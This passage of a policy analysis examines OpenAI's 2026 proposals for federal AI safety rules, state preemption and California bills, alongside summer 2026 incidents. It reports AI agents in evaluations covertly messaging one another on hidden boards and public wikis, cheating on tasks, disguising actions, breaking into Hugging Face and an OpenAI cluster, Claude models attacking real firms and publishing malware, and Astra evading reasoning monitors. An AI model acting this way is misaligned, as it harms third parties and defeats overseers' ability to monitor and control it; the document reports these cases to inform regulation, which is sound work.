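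Informal pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, though, because it depends on who is in office. An administration that wanted a release to go ahead could ignore CAISI's warning. OpenAI disliked the informality for a different reason. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued in July that an "undefined federal process" could not produce a coherent safety regime, and he wanted a consistent procedure that would get new models to trusted users quickly.

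### Technical assessments and recursive self-improvement

Testing at release can miss a model that a company is already using internally. OpenAI therefore proposed periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds. Private organisations would carry out the assessments using standards written by CAISI, which would also certify these organisations and could give grants to new ones. The assessors would look first at progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, model security, internal monitoring, and whether safeguards work.

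OpenAI called recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and admitted that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. CAISI would develop the measures with AI companies, academics, national security agencies and foreign partners. Companies would share their measurements with CAISI, certified assessors would check them periodically, and CAISI would tell policymakers whether safeguards were keeping up. OpenAI did not propose a level of progress at which a developer would have to slow down or stop, or a requirement to publish these assessments.

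The term was unsettled, even within OpenAI. In June the company wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, which it described as AI accelerating AI development. In September Lehane reported that AI was speeding up parts of the company's research but said this "is not recursive self-improvement". He was using a stricter definition, in which AI systems independently drive the development of successive generations. Developers could have to report quite different things depending on which definition Congress chose.

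Khan sees the choice of measure as the most lasting source of influence in the framework, because whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. CAISI would formally write the methods, but it would develop them with the companies and rely on data they supply. If a method measured how much faster a laboratory's research goes with AI than without it, for example, only the laboratory would have the records, and it would clearly prefer a method that gave a low number. Khan doesn't want to exclude the companies, since they have much of the expertise. The proposed safeguards are published methods, independent validation, and a public body with the final say.

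Khan also questions the use of private assessors. The federal government relies on them to check the security of cloud services, which are too numerous for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. The argument is persuasive for so few companies, although it is in some tension with Khan's warning against giving a new institution several untried jobs at once.

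### Preemption and the danger of a gap

OpenAI wrote that once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, Congress should preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education. This position offered the public considerably more than the company's 2025 request.

The company's reasons had changed less. In July Lehane argued, much as Kwon had in 2024, that federal experts should handle national security risks. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*, an issue of its policy newsletter from that summer, warned that different state rules would cause confusion about which models companies could deploy, when, and to whom. Existing state laws could hardly cause such confusion, since none requires approval before a release.

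Khan sees the order in which the parts take effect as the main danger. Congress can displace state law with a single sentence, but CAISI's methods and a pool of qualified assessors will take years to build. If preemption came first, SB 53 would lapse before the federal system worked. OpenAI's phrase "in place" does not resolve this, since it could mean either that the framework has become law or that it is working.

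Congress could avoid most of this gap. Publication, incident reporting and whistleblower protection don't depend on CAISI's new tests, so federal versions could start on the day the state versions lapsed. Audits would need more preparation, but Congress could leave state audit rules in force until the federal ones began. The pre-release evaluations could come later without reducing existing protection, because the three state laws have no equivalent. The risk is that a bill preempts the state laws but postpones everything else.

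Mowshowitz was more concerned about how much preemption would cover. He could accept a federal law that displaced state provisions similar to its own, for example on audits, but a law that displaced state action on all frontier risks would go much further. A state ban on releasing models with a known weakness like the one in the example above would probably be preempted because it concerned a frontier risk, even though Congress had enacted no such ban. On that reading, no state could pass another bill like SB 1047, even if Congress never legislated on the subject again.

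He still thought the blueprint might become the minimum deal worth considering if its details were good. But he also feared that the executive branch might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively, and that Congress might weaken requirements that were already compromises in the states and then treat the problem as solved. These objections apply to almost any federal AI law, but they matter more when the law also removes the states' power to act. Nathan Calvin of Encode liked much of the paper but was also very wary of accepting preemption, according to Mowshowitz.

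### The resilience programme and competition

The third part of the blueprint is less precise. OpenAI wants tighter export controls on chips, more computing capacity, and public investment in biological and cyber defence. It also wants the AI safety institutes of democratic countries to develop shared ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Finally, it asks for legal certainty for companies that collaborate on safety, which Khan reads as a request for an antitrust safe harbour, meaning protection from claims that rivals are colluding. Existing protections of this kind in cybersecurity mostly cover sharing narrow facts about threats. OpenAI's version would also cover discussions of evaluation methods and best practices, which rivals could use to coordinate what they release and when.

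OpenAI said the framework should not lock the industry's current structure into law. Khan replies that audits and evaluations could make it costly for any start-up to reach the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. Gogia told CSO Online that such rules tend to favour the largest developers, who help write the thresholds and audit templates that others then follow.

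### Altman in Washington

Altman took the proposals to Washington on 3 June. He had meetings planned at the White House and met congressional leaders of both parties, including House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. According to Rozen, he went to argue against requiring government approval for new models and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing. OpenAI wanted the department to hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

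OpenAI's paper asked for mandatory evaluation, while Altman opposed a requirement to get approval. The Next Web confused the two when it treated the visit as an effort to keep federal review voluntary. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that Altman had posted that Trump's order "gets the balance right". The post blurred his message, because his company was asking for mandatory reviews led by CAISI.

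Altman said in a brief interview for Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* that he believed policymakers could reconcile the order with mandatory review. After meeting Altman, Johnson talked about a "light touch" framework. Altman also planned to discuss sharing the wealth from AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. That week Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies.

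Few people expected quick legislation. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, was about to come out, but Semafor's reporters found it hard to imagine a deal that year. Many Democrats wanted to wait until after the November elections, when they might have more influence over the text, and populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a win. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who was also due to meet Altman, replied "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something before the end of the year.

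## The incidents and capability gains of summer 2026

When Altman met congressional leaders on 3 June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for about three weeks. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed some of these messages, and had also noticed agents getting onto the internet when they should have had no access. OpenAI's leaders who handled the later security response did not realise that a message board existed. OpenAI disclosed these details in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, about six weeks after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

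### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the full safeguards of its public products to find out what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team rebuilt the server, unintentionally erasing the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were online again.

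On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that OpenAI released to the public that week, also took part. Agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

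OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but assumed in their reasoning that the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

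OpenAI put more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for regulation because if agents were only looking for answers, a developer could hide the answers better. But METR describes agents trying to defeat the evaluation itself, and OpenAI's June blueprint relies heavily on evaluations. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. That finding strengthens the case that California's deception clause covers the break-in, if the deception materially raised catastrophic risk.

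The researchers had six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope. They did not examine the earlier activity in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster, and they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report noted. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admitted that, while editing, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back. METR stood by its findings and praised OpenAI's openness.

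OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The system wasn't running on these tests. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

### The websites OpenAI did not disclose

In late July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) described the breach as an isolated event, a view that held for about five weeks.

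On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which had used the site since May to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

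Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly. This evidence does not establish whether the company knew about the episode when it made its July statement. Four people said some investigators at OpenAI had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claims about its legal team false. It also said the German activity did not belong in the Hugging Face report because it was unrelated. That is a fair reason to leave the activity out of the report, but a poor reason for not disclosing it separately.

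More sites used by OpenAI's agents became public on 9 September, the day of the company's request to Congress. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters, drew on findings from six sets of investigators. One researcher had counted 18 new sites and another group 23, while *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) put the minimum at 12. Satter and Seetharaman considered the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI said that a continuing review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in.

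The wiki episode is less serious than the break-in but harder to dismiss. In a hacking test, a developer asks the model to attack something, whereas the agents on the wikis appear to have been answering research questions, some about cancer rates in Iowa, with permission to read the web but not to post on it. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. The notice rule Lehane proposed that day might not have required it to, because the rule applies when a model gets around another organisation's security controls, and a wiki that anyone can edit has few such controls.

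### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs, and a week later its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins. In each case the company had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

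In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the activity.

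Anthropic argued that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had a false belief about where they were. This distinguishes them from OpenAI's case, where agents broke out of their test environment. The argument is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that by September, Anthropic was most worried about the model's recklessness.

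The fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September, took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. The UK AI Security Institute had separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own test, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

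### GPT-6 Astra and its "critical" rating

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing a model that was much better at hacking. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a "critical" rating for Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model is critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

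- it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the company's first model at that level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and had paused some training. It released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

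The safety evidence was mixed. In a simulated test based on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, records that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in every setting.

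The Trump administration reviewed Astra before release under its voluntary framework. Altman confirmed this to Axios, but the public could not learn what officials had tested or whether they had asked for changes. OpenAI itself defined "critical", ran the evaluation that applied the definition, and judged the safeguards good enough. It released the model about four weeks after its first warning.

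### Pachocki's essay and the automated research intern

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay saying that the moment called for "extreme caution". He expects the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He writes that researchers have no good theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so they have to watch what it does. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the model's reasoning.

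Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning is becoming less effective, for reasons that go beyond Astra. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which gives models an incentive to make the text look good. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

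This goes further than the June blueprint, which set no point at which a developer would have to stop. Pachocki's position is in obvious tension with his statements that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that defending against other people's AI is the best argument for training smarter models quickly. He responds that companies should coordinate to slow down where necessary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found the same view spreading among AI executives and researchers, who doubted that they could safely slow the race on their own.

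OpenAI published the evidence for faster research on the same day, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the start of the year the median researcher had used agents only modestly, but by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

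These numbers are better evidence of heavy use than of faster progress. An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and the number of experiments grew partly because more computing power was available. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. Some press coverage made the change sound bigger than OpenAI had. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting, but OpenAI wrote that several had seen attendance fall and one had stopped holding them. Even so, success rates generally rose between January and July, and OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

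### Altman's statements from July to September

Altman's public position changed less than events did. On 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after weeks of talks with officials, he said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

Altman returned to Capitol Hill on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development and that OpenAI had "changed tack". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg and Politico, reported narrower support, saying that he "certainly" supported legislation on cybersecurity guardrails. He said he had not discussed specific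 bills. He thought the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but did not commit to making the tests mandatory.

The more modest version is more credible because it quotes Altman, while Semafor's brief item does not quote him on slowing AI. In that version, Altman does not go quite as far as OpenAI, whose blueprint had called for mandatory testing eight weeks earlier.

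Altman was still praising the voluntary process in early September. In an Axios interview published on 3 September, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he called the review of Astra productive and said that working closely with governments' safety institutes would become more important. He said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony, but that it now appeared "very hard to get Congress to do big things". Six days later, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory AI safety rules before it adjourned.

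### The case for rules and OpenAI's motives

The incidents make a strong case for mandatory reporting. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but outside researchers had to uncover the wiki activity, and Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones. The European Union already requires reporting, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to EU regulators. But the requirement has important limits, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

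The incidents are a weaker argument for testing models just before release, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused them during training or evaluation. To help prevent such incidents, a rule would have to cover training and internal evaluation. Astra is a better argument for outside testing, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to judge its own safeguards sufficient.

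On 15 July, four days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, Lehane was already calling for federal testing, independent audits and incident reporting, so the break-in cannot explain why OpenAI first supported those measures. It could explain why the company became more insistent and added a proposed duty to notify organisations whose systems a model had entered during development.

Lehane's September post cites Astra, the research figures and Pachocki's essay as reasons to act, but does not name Hugging Face. Shah at Reuters tied the request to the rogue agents, and also mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI might have asked for rules that week because its own models alarmed it, or because it wanted a better headline than the one about undisclosed websites.

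## What OpenAI asked for on 9 September 2026

Lehane's post lists five federal requests: common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, greater national preparedness, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He presents all five as the path already laid out in the June blueprint. Most of what was new in September is in a later passage, which is mainly about voluntary industry standards. There, Lehane also asks that developers be required to monitor their models for misalignment and to notify any organisation that a model breaks into.

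Congress would have had to make many decisions itself to turn the post into a bill. That's normal for a blog post, and the blueprint covers some of the missing points. But Lehane wanted a law within about three months, which left little time to settle the rest.

### Testing, outside assessment and cybersecurity

A developer would have to put its most capable models through common tests and let outsiders examine them. Lehane does not say who would run the tests, whether they would come before release, or who would see the results. In June OpenAI had said that CAISI would test each model before release, and that the developer would publish the findings and decide for itself whether to go ahead. Lehane's September post doesn't mention CAISI, but it refers readers to the blueprint, so OpenAI's position had probably not changed. Still, someone who read only the September post could easily think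 that OpenAI wanted a test that models must pass.

"Independent assessment" is also vague. It must include technical assessments, because Lehane repeats elsewhere in the post that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for them, and it may also include yearly compliance audits. He mentions audits only in connection with the states, where OpenAI now also supported the audit provisions of a Massachusetts frontier safety bill.

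On cybersecurity, the post contains little more than the phrase "stronger cybersecurity protections". In June this meant guarding the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI wanted California to require a second kind of protection throughout a model's development, to stop the model itself from getting around the developer's internal controls. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still fail at the second kind, for example by running a hacking test with an open connection to the internet, which is roughly what went wrong at Anthropic.

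The second kind is expensive. OpenAI said tightening security for its own training and evaluation runs had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lehane doesn't specify which kind Congress should require, how strong the protections should be, or who would check them.

### Incident reporting and national preparedness

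Lehane supports federal reporting requirements for "other serious AI incidents", meaning incidents other than break-ins at outside organisations, but writes that OpenAI is still working out which incidents to include and what the requirements should be. He gives no deadline and names no office that would receive the reports.

The June list covered only incidents involving deployed models. Lehane does not say whether OpenAI still wanted that limit, but it probably didn't, because the company was developing its own framework for reporting misalignment incidents and monitoring models in internal use. When OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters in July, no other organisation owned the computers, so the proposed duty to notify victims would not have applied. Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone would have depended entirely on the definition of the category that Lehane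 left open.

He does not explain "greater national preparedness". The corresponding part of the blueprint covered biological defence, cyber defence, chips and computing capacity, which are mainly jobs for the government. A developer would probably have to do nothing under this heading unless it wanted to sell its models to federal agencies, in which case it would need to get them evaluated.

### Recursive self-improvement and when to stop

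Lehane repeats the June call for shared measures of recursive self-improvement but leaves out the procedure. He wants governments to use the measures to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", which OpenAI had not proposed in June. He writes that safety should come first if a company cannot meet a bar without slowing the growth of its models' capabilities.

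This would be the most important addition in the post if it were clearly a request to Congress, but Lehane addresses it to "governments" in general. His summary at the top of the post puts slowing or stopping under global standards, separately from the national requirements. A senator could therefore write a bill with testing, outside assessments, incident reporting and monitoring but no stopping rule, and OpenAI could fairly say that Congress had done what the company asked.

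The bar is undefined. If Congress set it at a model that can do a month of a skilled researcher's work without help, someone would have to decide which tasks count and whether the model had done them unaided. Congress would also have to decide whether the company must stop training, internal use or public release. A rule that applied only to release would come too late for this risk, because a model can speed up AI research as soon as the company's own staff use it.

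OpenAI also promises not to pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can do so safely, and to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Lehane notes that the company's Preparedness Framework already requires it to slow or stop such work. OpenAI writes that framework and, as Constantin reported, was rewriting it at the time, so the commitment is no substitute for a standard set by someone else.

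### Monitoring for misalignment

Lehane writes that developers "should be required to monitor for these misaligned behaviors" and to demonstrate that they have effective safeguards. He says this under a heading about industry standards, after remarking that laws alone will not make advanced AI safe, so it's somewhat unclear whether he wants Congress to impose the duty or the laboratories to impose it on one another. "Required" most naturally suggests a law, and he adds that industry standards would complement federal rules, not replace them.

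In practice, a developer would have to record what its models do in training, testing and internal use, have people or other models check the records, and keep evidence that the checks work. At its most extensive, this could resemble OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, which covers the complete record of each task, including the model's written reasoning.

A legal duty could have made a difference in July. A law covering evaluations would have required OpenAI to turn on its monitoring system, or something equally good, for the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

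Deciding what counts as effective is difficult. If Congress required a particular method, such as reading models' written reasoning, developers might have to maintain a monitor that no longer caught much, given the decline Pachocki described. If Congress set only the goal, each company would judge its own monitor unless someone else had the power to check it. Lehane does not say who a developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards to, or what would happen if it failed.

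*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article for The Next Web, wrongly lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's demands. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and a gate blocks deployment until the model has undergone that evaluation. Lehane mentions a gate once, describing one that OpenAI had introduced for Astra "before broader internal deployment". That gate was mandatory for OpenAI's own teams and controlled wider use within the company, not release to the public.

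The mistake is understandable, since Congress could decide that a gate is the best way for developers to demonstrate their safeguards. But a legal gate would have been a much bigger request, because someone would have to decide whether a model had passed. If a government office made that decision, OpenAI would have been asking for the veto it had rejected in June.

### Written notice to the victims of a break-in

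The most precise request in the post is for "prompt written notice to affected parties". A developer would have to give notice when a model that it was developing or evaluating did both of the following:

- got around another organisation's security controls without authorisation;
- materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

The notice would go to the victim, who mainly needs to know which passwords to change and what data was lost. Under SB 53, a developer instead reports a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which can look for patterns across companies. Congress could require both kinds of report.

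The idea came out of OpenAI's attempt to change SB 53. On 21 August the company's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The post also included the request for cybersecurity protections throughout development. Press accounts focus on the monitoring, but Lehane writes that OpenAI had also advocated the written-notice duty in California. Constantin described OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law, which the company had opposed a year earlier.

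Constantin, citing Politico, reported that the break-in at Hugging Face had triggered none of California's disclosure rules. That may be slightly too definite, given the law's deception clause, but OpenAI evidently still saw a gap in the rules. It made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended, and none of the four California bills that Lehane endorsed in September would close the gap.

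OpenAI changed the wording slightly between August and September. The August version concerned confidential information. The September version adds protected systems, so it would cover an agent that wrecked a server without reading anything private. It also adds the word "materially", which would exclude trivial intrusions but let the developer judge, at least at first, what is trivial.

Hugging Face would clearly have been entitled to notice, as would the company whose live database Claude Opus 4.7 reached during one of Anthropic's tests. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published is a harder case, because a developer might not know who owned all the systems that downloaded it. It's also unclear whether "development or evaluation" includes a finished model that a company's staff use for ordinary work. A model already on sale would seem to fall outside the duty and be covered instead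 by whatever general reporting rules Congress wrote.

"Prompt" notice has no specified deadline. If the time limit ran from when the developer discovered the break-in, a company that did not look hard for break-ins would have longer to report them. Anthropic, for example, did not find a January break-in until August. This is presumably why Lehane connects the notice duty to monitoring.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because a victim often doesn't know who was behind an intrusion, or even that one happened, and so can't complain that nobody told it. Sending a regulator a copy of each notice wouldn't fully solve this, but a regulator with access to a developer's monitoring records could at least check the notices against those records. Even so, this request is probably the easiest for Congress to enact, because it needs no new testing office and no agreement about which capabilities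 are dangerous.

### What changed after the June blueprint

| Subject | June blueprint | September post | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, with no veto | Common testing requirements, with no tester named | Same aim, less detail |
| Technical assessments | Periodic, by assessors that CAISI certifies | Federal requirement preferred | Unchanged |
| Yearly compliance audits | Required of large developers | Supported in the states | Absent as a separate federal request |
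| Cybersecurity | Protection of unreleased weights | Stronger protections, unspecified | Same aim, less detail |
| Incident reporting | Incidents involving deployed models | Serious incidents, still to be defined | Reopened |
| Notice to victims of a break-in | None | Prompt and in writing | New |
| Monitoring for misalignment | Assessors review internal monitoring | Developers must monitor and demonstrate safeguards | New as a duty |
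| Measures of recursive self-improvement | CAISI develops them with companies and others | Shared measures | Unchanged |
| Bars for slowing or stopping | None | Governments should set them | New, but not clearly addressed to Congress |
| National preparedness | Detailed programme | Mentioned without details | Same aim, less detail |
| Whistleblowers and liability | Protection from retaliation; no blanket safe harbours | None | Absent |
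| Preemption | Once a comprehensive framework is in place | None | Absent |

Lehane still cites the blueprint as the way forward, so he has not withdrawn the parts he leaves out. The most noticeable omission is preemption. He again writes that Congress can "ultimately codify" the states' baseline, but he does not add that it should then override their laws. He even writes that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

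Lehane's tone towards the states had also changed. In July he had warned of "policy creep" and "chaos at the state level". In the September post, the only fragmented system he complained about was one in which laboratories write their own rules. OpenAI may have decided that a fight over preemption would prevent any bill from passing before the adjournment, or Lehane may have left the subject to the blueprint.

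Lehane also names no federal bill. He refers to "several serious frontier safety proposals" and expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if OpenAI would have designed it differently. In July he had been more specific, calling a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step with many provisions worthy of support. Naming no bill in September left OpenAI free to back whichever one advanced, and meant that nobody in Congress could hold the company to a particular text.

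### Who would have to comply

Lehane wants the rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", but he proposes no threshold. The rules would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier, and obligations would be proportionate to capabilities and risks.

Capability-based regulation depends on what a model can do, while "well-resourced" describes the company that made it. The two criteria now cover nearly the same laboratories, but they can conflict. A small company that used cheaper methods to build a model capable of attacking well-defended systems would fall under a capability test but not a resources test. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by reserving its heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

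Congress would also have to decide whether "most capable" is relative or absolute. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If the threshold were relative, the rules would stop covering a model as dangerous as Astra once it was no longer among the leaders. An absolute threshold would keep it covered, but the rules would gradually reach more of the smaller developers that Lehane wants to leave alone. An absolute threshold makes more sense for safety, since a biological weapon is just as deadly when a better model exists. But Congress would then need to lighten some of the duties for smaller firms or pay for part of the testing.

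Lehane writes that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that open-weight models are useful in cybersecurity and for users who need to run AI locally because of sovereignty, security or data location. He adds that most of these models are not at the frontier and compete on cost, control and speed of response. OpenAI had also signed a public letter supporting open weights.

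Lehane does not ask for an outright exemption for open-weight models like the one in the White House's voluntary review, so an open-weight model at the frontier would presumably need the same tests as any other. Its developer could meet the duties before release, including monitoring during training and reporting break-ins, but could not fully meet those after release, because it can neither monitor how people use downloaded copies nor recall them. Lehane doesn't say whether Congress should require safeguards that keep working after release. Doing so would in effect ban open-weight models at the frontier. Otherwise, the tests before release would have to be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones.

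### The four California bills

Lehane writes that until Congress acts, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorses four California bills that the legislature had already passed, and says OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI (2026) had already supported at least one of the four, SB 1119, the bill on children and chatbots, in a letter to Governor Newsom on 28 August.

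SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for recognising organisations competent to assess AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls them independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

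The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. An earlier version offered a strong incentive to do so, which the law firm Pillsbury described as a "certification shield". It would have given developers of certified systems a defence against certain civil claims. In the final version, the fact that a company underwent an audit under a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it. This is better for victims but gives developers less reason to seek an audit voluntarily.

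OpenAI's support for SB 813 is slightly at odds with Lehane's July post, which said that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews". Private organisations will conduct the reviews in California, but the state agency will have to judge the benchmarks and methods that applicants propose, which is fairly technical work. Lehane's explanation is that California could help establish the rules until Congress acts.

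AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the bill's successive versions. The state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register. Legislators weakened the independence rules as they revised the bill. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, and adds a general ban on interests that would impair their objectivity.

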